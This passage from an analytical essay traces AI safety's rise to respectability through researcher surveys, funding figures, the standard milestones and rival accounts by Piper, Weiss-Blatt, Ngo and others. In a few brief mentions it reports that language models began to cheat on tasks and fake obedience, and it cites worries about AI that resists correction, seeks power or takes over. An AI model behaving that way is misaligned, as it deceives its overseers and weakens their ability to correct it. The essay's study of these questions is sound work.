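AI Impacts avoids this by inviting everyone it can find on a list of authors, but many don't answer, and the response rate has halved since 2016. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations, and about 760 people put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. The true share among everyone invited would be about 4 per cent if all those who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, and about 96 per cent if they would all have given at least 10 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But they could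 only compare groups by characteristics they already knew, so they couldn't check whether response rates differed by opinion about AI, which could bias the results.

The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. People at these companies have the best view of the technology, and some of them are the most worried.

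Public accounts of the surveys often left out their qualifications. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction from failure to control AI. The figure came from the 162 people who had answered that version of the question in 2022. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 that gave a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines omitted that the estimate also covered human disempowerment.

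AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint about small numbers. Everyone who completed the survey faced two questions about outcomes of this kind, so the median of 5 per cent doesn't depend on a few hundred people. That is a good defence of the median, but it doesn't show that researchers agree on it. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is about right for the size of the risk, though very few people at either quartile would call it zero.

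Time limits also cause confusion. The Los Angeles Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) came from an estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that is similar to the survey's median. But Hubinger's estimate was for extinction within a decade, whereas the general survey question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive.

### How many know the argument

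Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central step in the argument of *Superintelligence*, which was published about ten years earlier.

Some of the others may have known the idea by another name, such as power-seeking. Even so, most of these experts had accepted the concern without having heard one of the main arguments for it under its usual name. This is roughly what one would expect if acceptance spread more through colleagues and news reports than through books.

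Field also found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. He suggests that explaining the basic ideas would help. That assumes ignorance causes the lack of concern, but the lack of concern may instead cause the ignorance, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to learn the concepts. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations, so testing them would take an experiment that taught the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptics.

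Experts who know the concepts also disagree. In 2024 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, published 17 interviews with experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer, Euan McLean, met more opposition to it than he had expected. The experts also disagreed about strategy. Some thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, and some that it had been too insular or too close to the AI companies.

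### People, papers and money

The field has grown enormously by any count, but the counts measure different things. Soares's figure of fewer than five people in 2014 covered only full-time technical work on alignment. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field on LessWrong, put the 2025 total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 of them in technical work. The inclusion of policy staff explains part of the increase since 2014, but clearly not most of it.

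The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that published research on AI safety roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. Its broad definition includes work on robustness and on explaining what models do, much of it by people with no interest in extinction risk, so a count restricted to existential risk would be far smaller.

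Funding is the hardest to compare because the roughly $7 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and Open Philanthropy's $205 million since January 2024 both exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

This growth did not require outside approval. A field with its own donors, training programmes and forums can grow a hundredfold without changing how other researchers work, and the study of safety and ethics papers found that most co-authorship stayed within each group. Surveys are therefore needed to find out whether researchers outside the field have accepted its concerns.

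When researchers answer in their own words, few mention extinction. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, respondents rated a list of dangers over the next thirty years. 83 per cent expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are consistent with the median of 10 per cent, since a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about lesser harms that are more likely.

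Two newer studies offer less evidence of the rise than they seem to. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI slowed down. The sample is small, and there is no earlier round to compare it with.

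The 2024 survey has a more reliable figure on how fast researchers want AI to progress, though it predates the alarms of 2026. AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. The share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5 to 9 per cent since the previous survey. But 34 per cent chose a pace slower than the current one, and the same share chose a faster one.

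## Why these five events, and what rival accounts make of them

In the surveys, support for safety research grew most between 2016 and 2019, and researchers' estimates of the danger barely changed in the year of the extinction statement. A list of milestones based on those figures would differ from the standard one, which includes the five events largely because they are easy to retell.

### What makes a milestone

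All five events have a date and left a text that later writers can quote or link to, from a single sentence to a whole book. Famous people lent their names, including Hawking and Musk in 2015 and Hinton and Altman in 2023. Usually an organisation also had a reason to keep reminding people of the event. The Future of Life Institute ran both conferences and still describes them on its website, and the Center for AI Safety maintains the list of people who signed its statement.

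*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits the pattern least well. None of its six authors was famous in 2016, but Google's name made up for that. No organisation commemorates the paper with anniversaries, and it has stayed known through citations instead.

Gradual changes have none of these advantages. Deep learning probably did more than any conference to make people believe in powerful AI, but it improved over years, and no signed document marked its progress. Support for safety research grew after 2016 among thousands of researchers, most of whom never announced that they had changed their minds.

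Shared features are easy to find among five chosen events, so a better test is to look at events that had some of the same features but did not make the list.

| Event | Text to quote | Famous names | Organisation with a reason to commemorate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Yes | Within the profession | Yes, but as part of another history |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
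| Future of Life Institute's third conference, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not for long |

Two of these support the explanation. The 2019 conference produced no joint letter or set of principles for later writers to quote. The British government had good reason to celebrate Bletchley until fifteen months later, when it dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

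People did commemorate the 2009 panel. Horvitz named it as the origin of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, so it became a milestone in the history of how the profession governs itself. Accounts of AI safety's rise to respectability leave it out because the panel's members were sceptical.

The two letters had all four features and still aren't on the list. One was about a different danger, and the other asked for a pause that never happened. So the features probably determine which events people can easily remember, and the plot determines which of those they use. This explanation is only plausible, because it rests on loose judgements about ten events.

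### Conferences that create a field

The management scholars Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer offered a way to think about such gatherings in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (2008), their introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Management Studies*. A field-configuring event brings together people from different professions, organisations and places for a few hours or days. They can talk face to face without an agenda, exchange information and work out together what is going on, and the event includes some ceremony. They leave with reputations and contacts that they can use elsewhere for other purposes.

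The San Juan conference of 2015 fits this description almost exactly. It brought together DeepMind's founders, economists, lawyers and Yudkowsky. How people used the conference afterward mattered more than anything they agreed on there. Musk pointed to the "leading AI researchers" behind the letter when he gave his $10 million, Soares used the conference to open a fundraiser, and the institute could show the next people it invited who had come before. The participants did not need to share a view of extinction for any of this to happen, which helps explain how a conference with so little agreement could have such large effects.

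Lampel and Meyer's description also distinguishes San Juan from the 2009 panel. That panel had a famous venue and a published report, but nearly all its members were AI researchers, and they had no outsiders to recruit or donors to impress.

But only two of the five milestones were gatherings. People read *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone. The extinction statement was ceremonial and gave people reputations that they then used elsewhere, but it involved no face-to-face conversation. The idea also risks becoming circular. Nobody can tell that a conference has configured a field until the field exists, so historians will tend to find such events behind successful fields and overlook similar conferences that no field grew from.

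### How movements win credibility

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross were interested in slower processes. In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005) they studied collective efforts to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. They proposed four conditions that make such a movement likely to arise or succeed:

- Intellectuals of high status are unhappy with the dominant ideas of their field.
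- The movement has access to resources such as jobs, money and prestige.
- Its members have places where they can spend time with possible recruits.
- They present their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to convince.

The last condition explains *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a milestone that Lampel and Meyer's idea can't explain. The paper restated a worry about superintelligence as a set of experiments with cleaning robots, which is the sort of translation Frickel and Gross had in mind. The second condition covers the money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The third covers LessWrong, student groups and training programmes, where most of the recruiting happened, though none of them is on the standard list.

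Frickel and Gross's first condition, that high-status scholars have complaints about their field, fits AI safety's later growth but not its origin. In 2000 the complaint came from Yudkowsky, who had no degree or academic position. Frickel and Gross would have expected such a movement to stay small, and it did for more than ten years. By 2014 Stuart Russell was telling his fellow AI researchers that they were pursuing the wrong goal.

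They wrote about movements that fight for recognition within universities. AI safety could do without much of that recognition because it found employers and donors elsewhere, and AI research was also moving out of universities. According to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors less than a decade ago, so an academic laboratory could have built the first GPT, but OpenAI built it instead.

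Frickel and Gross also don't address whether a movement is right, and their conditions would fit a group with baseless fears equally well. The conditions leave out deep learning, though a movement that predicts powerful machines gains credibility when the machines arrive, however well or badly it presents its ideas.

### Whether the concern was ever fringe

Writers with rival accounts disagree about what became respectable, and some dispute that anything did. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has covered AI risk for years, argued in *A Field Guide to AI Safety* that the field was once fringe but concern about the risk never was. Asterisk published the piece shortly after the extinction statement.

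The early record supports her. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a similar warning from 1960 by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought the "catastrophe" of machine dominance drew nearer as machines became more capable. I. J. Good made his argument about self-improving machines five years later. These men were central to their field, and Michie's 1972 poll suggests others shared their concern.

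A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the AI safety community brought these ideas into the mainstream, because popular films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had already featured them. On this view, the Pope and the United Nations might have made their recent statements about AI even if MIRI had never existed.

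Wiener was famous, but his warning led to no research programme, institute or grants. Films such as *The Terminator* may even have made funding harder to get, because they gave doubters an easy way to mock the idea of dangerous AI. The eminent researchers on the 2009 panel knew about the idea and still advised the public not to worry.

Piper's distinction still withstands these objections better than the respectability story does. It fits the postdoc and the professor at Asilomar who hid their interest from each other, since both already had the concern and feared only being associated with the other people who held it. It also fits the surveys, in which researchers' estimates of the danger stayed fairly level while the subject became acceptable to discuss and fund. If she is right, the five milestones mark when people could begin to make a career of working on a problem that already worried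 them.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang asked how that career came to exist. Ahmed met the other four at CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy. Their 2024 study covers four places where the community makes and spreads its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

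The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading about how to make them safer. She eventually notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what governments think about AI. In this account, Bostrom's book is important because a student club can assign it every autumn, and the year it came out hardly matters.

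The four activities support one another. Forecasters turn a vague fear into a number that funders can act on, funders pay for research or offer prizes, and researchers share the results on forums where readers already know the vocabulary. This happens every week, so it explains how the field kept growing between the five milestones, which the milestones alone can't explain.

In the Princeton study, Ahmed and her colleagues call the result an epistemic community. Belfield used the same term in 2020, but his definition requires recognised expertise, and he applied it to AI researchers in general. Ahmed and her colleagues require only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they apply the term to the much smaller network around existential risk. Belfield sees belonging to such a community as an advantage that researchers should use while they can, whereas Ahmed and her colleagues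 see it as a reason for outsiders to look closely at where the community's claims come from.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a community that depends on trust and reputation, and has a large influence on policy for its size, may drift into a monoculture where nobody checks the basic assumptions. The paper proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their work.

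The charge of monoculture is only partly fair. People in the field argue with each other constantly, and Asterisk introduced Piper's guide by saying that researchers with over a decade in it "still have strong disagreements". FTX's Future Fund offered its largest prizes to people who could change its views. But the fund's own judges would have decided which arguments succeeded, and people who disagree about almost everything else can still share a view of which questions matter.

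The study explains how the community reproduces itself, but its bigger limitation is that it doesn't explain why anyone else listened. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023 because, by their own accounts, the new models had surprised them, not because of a forum or a prize.

### The funded campaign

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, points to money as a simpler explanation. Her Techdirt article *2023* describes a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" behind that year's headlines. She added up public grant records and found that organisations linked to effective altruism had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor, and by her count it supplied more than 90 per cent of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

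Her total has since doubled. Roytburg (2025) reports in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt's estimate had passed $1 billion and that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was using her research to argue that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks cited as evidence a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but 39 per cent in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms.

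The respectability story almost entirely leaves out funding, a gap Weiss-Blatt has filled. But not all her figures are correct. She wrote that when the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, Musk had provided nearly 90 per cent of its funds. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin had given the institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, according to its tax filings, compared with Musk's $10 million.

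The campaign's effect on the public is also hard to see. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". They worry about cheating, bias and jobs. Polls support this, with existential risk ranking last among Americans' concerns about AI in 2025. If a billion dollars went into making people fear extinction and they came away worried about their jobs, the money was poorly spent. The comparison with China doesn't show that the campaign had an effect either, because the two countries differ in far more than how much their philanthropists give.

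Weiss-Blatt has a better case about officials. Donors can fund the experts a minister consults without changing anyone else's opinion, and she points to reporting on how such donor-funded networks influenced Rishi Sunak's AI agenda and Biden's executive order. Even so, a minister can't judge whether research is sound by who pays the researcher. Open Philanthropy replied to Fortune that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

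Weiss-Blatt also accuses effective altruism of deception. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* uses old forum posts and a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman to argue that the movement attracted recruits by promoting malaria nets and then led them towards AI. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk "cannot be the public face" of effective altruism. Scott Alexander agreed that year that supporters "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer school on rationality, said that the movement's communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church", though he admitted he was exaggerating.

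These posts are uncomfortable reading for effective altruists, but they fit poorly with the idea of a campaign to spread fear of AI, since Yudkowsky and Alexander were advising people to talk about it less. Weiss-Blatt herself says the planning took place openly, in forum discussions, where people are unlikely to plan a deception. The movement also recognized that newcomers might feel misled, and a 2019 guide that Weiss-Blatt quotes told volunteers to mention several causes to prevent this. Some recruits who shifted their focus from poverty to AI were probably just convinced by the arguments.

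The dates matter more for the respectability story than for hers. In 2015, the year of the San Juan conference and Soares's "tipping point", two of AI safety's best-known supporters still considered the cause an embarrassment to their own movement.

Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, complained that a documentary had put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. This argument from authority would have been strong in 2012, when the field of AI safety lacked such credentials, but it is much weaker now that Hinton and Bengio agree with Yudkowsky on at least part of the question.

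### The same events as a failure

The most damaging rival account comes from an insider, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In August 2026 he began publishing *What just happened*, a series of retrospectives on the previous ten years. He accepts that the field became respectable, but thinks it went wrong in doing so.

Ngo starts with the early LessWrong, which he calls a beacon of intellectual clarity. Its members could build on simple ideas that academics only scoffed at, such as a machine with goals of its own. They then sought prestigious allies, partly through Bostrom's book and the Future of Life Institute's conferences. Musk and Altman were among the allies who took the danger most seriously. They responded by founding OpenAI, whose plan to make advanced AI "open" was close to the opposite of what the early community wanted.

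Ngo's best evidence is Open Philanthropy's grants. Karnofsky had doubted MIRI partly because nobody impressive endorsed it, and Ngo says he kept following prestige after he changed his mind. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy explained that MIRI's theoretical work had won little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that those researchers didn't yet take the danger seriously, so they were the wrong people to ask.

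The $30 million looked small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But TechCrunch later reported that only about $133 million of donations ever arrived, and

30 ÷ 133 = 23 per cent

so a donor who expected to add about 3 per cent had supplied more than a fifth. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that something will happen anyway, help it along a little, and turn out to have helped a great deal.

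The second instalment covers the research. Ngo describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step towards what he calls pragmatic alignment, in which people justified almost any work on AI by its supposed benefits for safety. Amodei, the paper's first author, argued that OpenAI needed stronger language models so that people could discuss human values with them, and he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Learning from human feedback, which Christiano and others had developed as a safety technique, also made the models far more useful. People preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from one more than 100 times larger.

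A later version, WebGPT, could browse the internet, and its developers presented it as a way to make models more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". People who had joined OpenAI to make AI safe therefore helped create the product that set off the commercial race.

Some of them argued that moving quickly was safer. If unused computing power and untried techniques pile up, somebody may combine them and make a sudden leap, so it is better to use them as they appear. Safety researchers call such a pile an overhang. The argument makes sense for one ingredient at a time, but Ngo points out that people applied it to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, until hardly anything was left to hold progress back.

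That February, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) had already criticised the attempt to fit in with machine learning. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and others, "including my past self", had pushed for it, and he considers it a significant mistake. The standard list presents *Concrete Problems* as the point when engineers began to talk about safety, but in Ngo's account safety researchers adopted the engineers' language and lost sight of part of what they had wanted to say.

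### Whether the founders would have done better

Much of this account is Ngo's recollection, which he often qualifies with "my understanding is". He now works on the theoretical research that he says the donors neglected, and he admits readers could accuse him of promoting his own field. Christiano disputes the importance of human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, though the small model's success against larger ones trained on examples is some evidence against this view.

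Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong and a pioneer of cryptocurrency, raised a different objection. He thinks people are generally bad at strategy, including those at MIRI. He wrote in reply to Ngo that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

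Ngo asked for proof that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, and that he couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting it until much later. He added that a former employee had told him after 2016 that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious attempt at general AI. Ngo then argued that the plan would at least have "failed gracefully", because MIRI meant to solve the theory first and the theory alone would have done no harm. In his second instalment, however, he mentions that MIRI had tried to justify building such a system itself, and he refers readers to Dai.

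Dai is right about the golden age. A group that intended to build a superintelligence in secret was not being cautious, and by the end of 2020 MIRI had admitted that its main research had largely failed. But his objection doesn't refute Ngo's account of OpenAI and Anthropic, because even if the founders' plan was worse, the people who replaced them may still have sped up the race they feared.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, another reply on LessWrong, questions whether the community could have acted differently. It argues that if winning a dispute inside a company takes half the staff and only 5 per cent share the concern, a public protest achieves little and recruiting has to come first. It also argues that clear thinking alone would not have persuaded machine-learning researchers before there were experiments to show them. Convincing experiments came only after 2024,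 when language models began to cheat on their tasks and fake obedience in ways that people could read.

Nobody can test how the decade would have gone without the AI safety movement. Google had already published the design behind GPT in 2017. A commenter on Ngo's first post suggested that improving AI was much easier than making it safe, so any movement that drew attention to the subject would have done more to improve AI than to make it safe. Ngo's answer is partly that two groups that each help to cause a harm are both morally responsible, even if either could have caused it alone. That is a fair judgement on the people involved, but it doesn't show how much later ChatGPT would have arrived without them.

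### An older kind of safety

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh question where the story begins. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), they systematically reviewed mainly peer-reviewed AI safety research and found much work on practical problems in existing systems, such as making a classifier robust against inputs designed to fool it, or explaining why a model gave a particular answer. They see this work as a natural extension of how engineers have long kept other technologies safe.

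Their list of milestones would look very different. It might include the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and which became a standard case in teaching software safety. It might also include the 2013 discovery that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a neural network misidentify it. Both came before Bostrom's book and owed nothing to him.

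Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, give the public the impression that safety is only about the end of the world, and turn people who reject predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general. The Paris summit gives some support to the last concern, since Vance dismissed "safety" as a whole there when he mocked the hand-wringing about it.

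Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also argue for a broad field, in which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They are wary of defining the field by catastrophe, and just as wary of treating it as a branch of safety engineering, because bias, misinformation and privacy may not look like engineering failures. A history that used their definition would have to include *Gender Shades*.

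A longer history risks applying a present-day category to people who had never heard of it. Most of the people who studied how classifiers could be fooled in 2013 didn't think of themselves as working on AI safety, so calling them its founders would be misleading. Engineers' methods are also designed for machines that break, whereas Bostrom worried about one that works perfectly and resists correction. But Russell and his co-authors brought the two traditions together in 2015, when they put the control of superintelligence under the same four headings as the verification of ordinary software.

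Still, the review casts doubt on the claim that AI safety as a whole rose from the fringe. If a large body of respectable research on safe AI existed all along, only one part of the field rose that way, and that part took the name "AI safety".

### How far the charge of Whig history holds

Butterfield accused Whig historians of choosing events by their outcome. The standard list has the same flaw, because it includes no sceptics and no failed campaigns. It also presents the sequence as progress, though Krueger remembers several moments when the field seemed about to become mainstream and didn't.

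The charge of believing in steady progress applies less to the community than to the list. Euan McLean conducted the interviews for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) between March 2023 and February 2024, during the field's supposed triumph, and asked experts whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Yudkowsky had already expressed despair publicly, and Ngo's series is as harsh as anything written by an outsider.

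Ngo's version has the same fault, however. He uses many of the same events and changes only the verdict, so the book, the conferences and the paper lead to a dangerous race instead of acceptance. Butterfield would have recognised the method, since Ngo still chooses events to fit the ending. Weiss-Blatt also works backwards, from the panic of 2023 to its donors. All three versions centre on the AI safety community and attribute to it a great deal of power over what happened. Piper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are useful correctives because they look at what people outside that community were thinking and doing.

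Besides hindsight, people's caution at the time can distort the record. While preparing his second instalment, Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few pre-ChatGPT discussions of the community's reluctance to criticise the AI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, which on LessWrong makes a post less visible. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.
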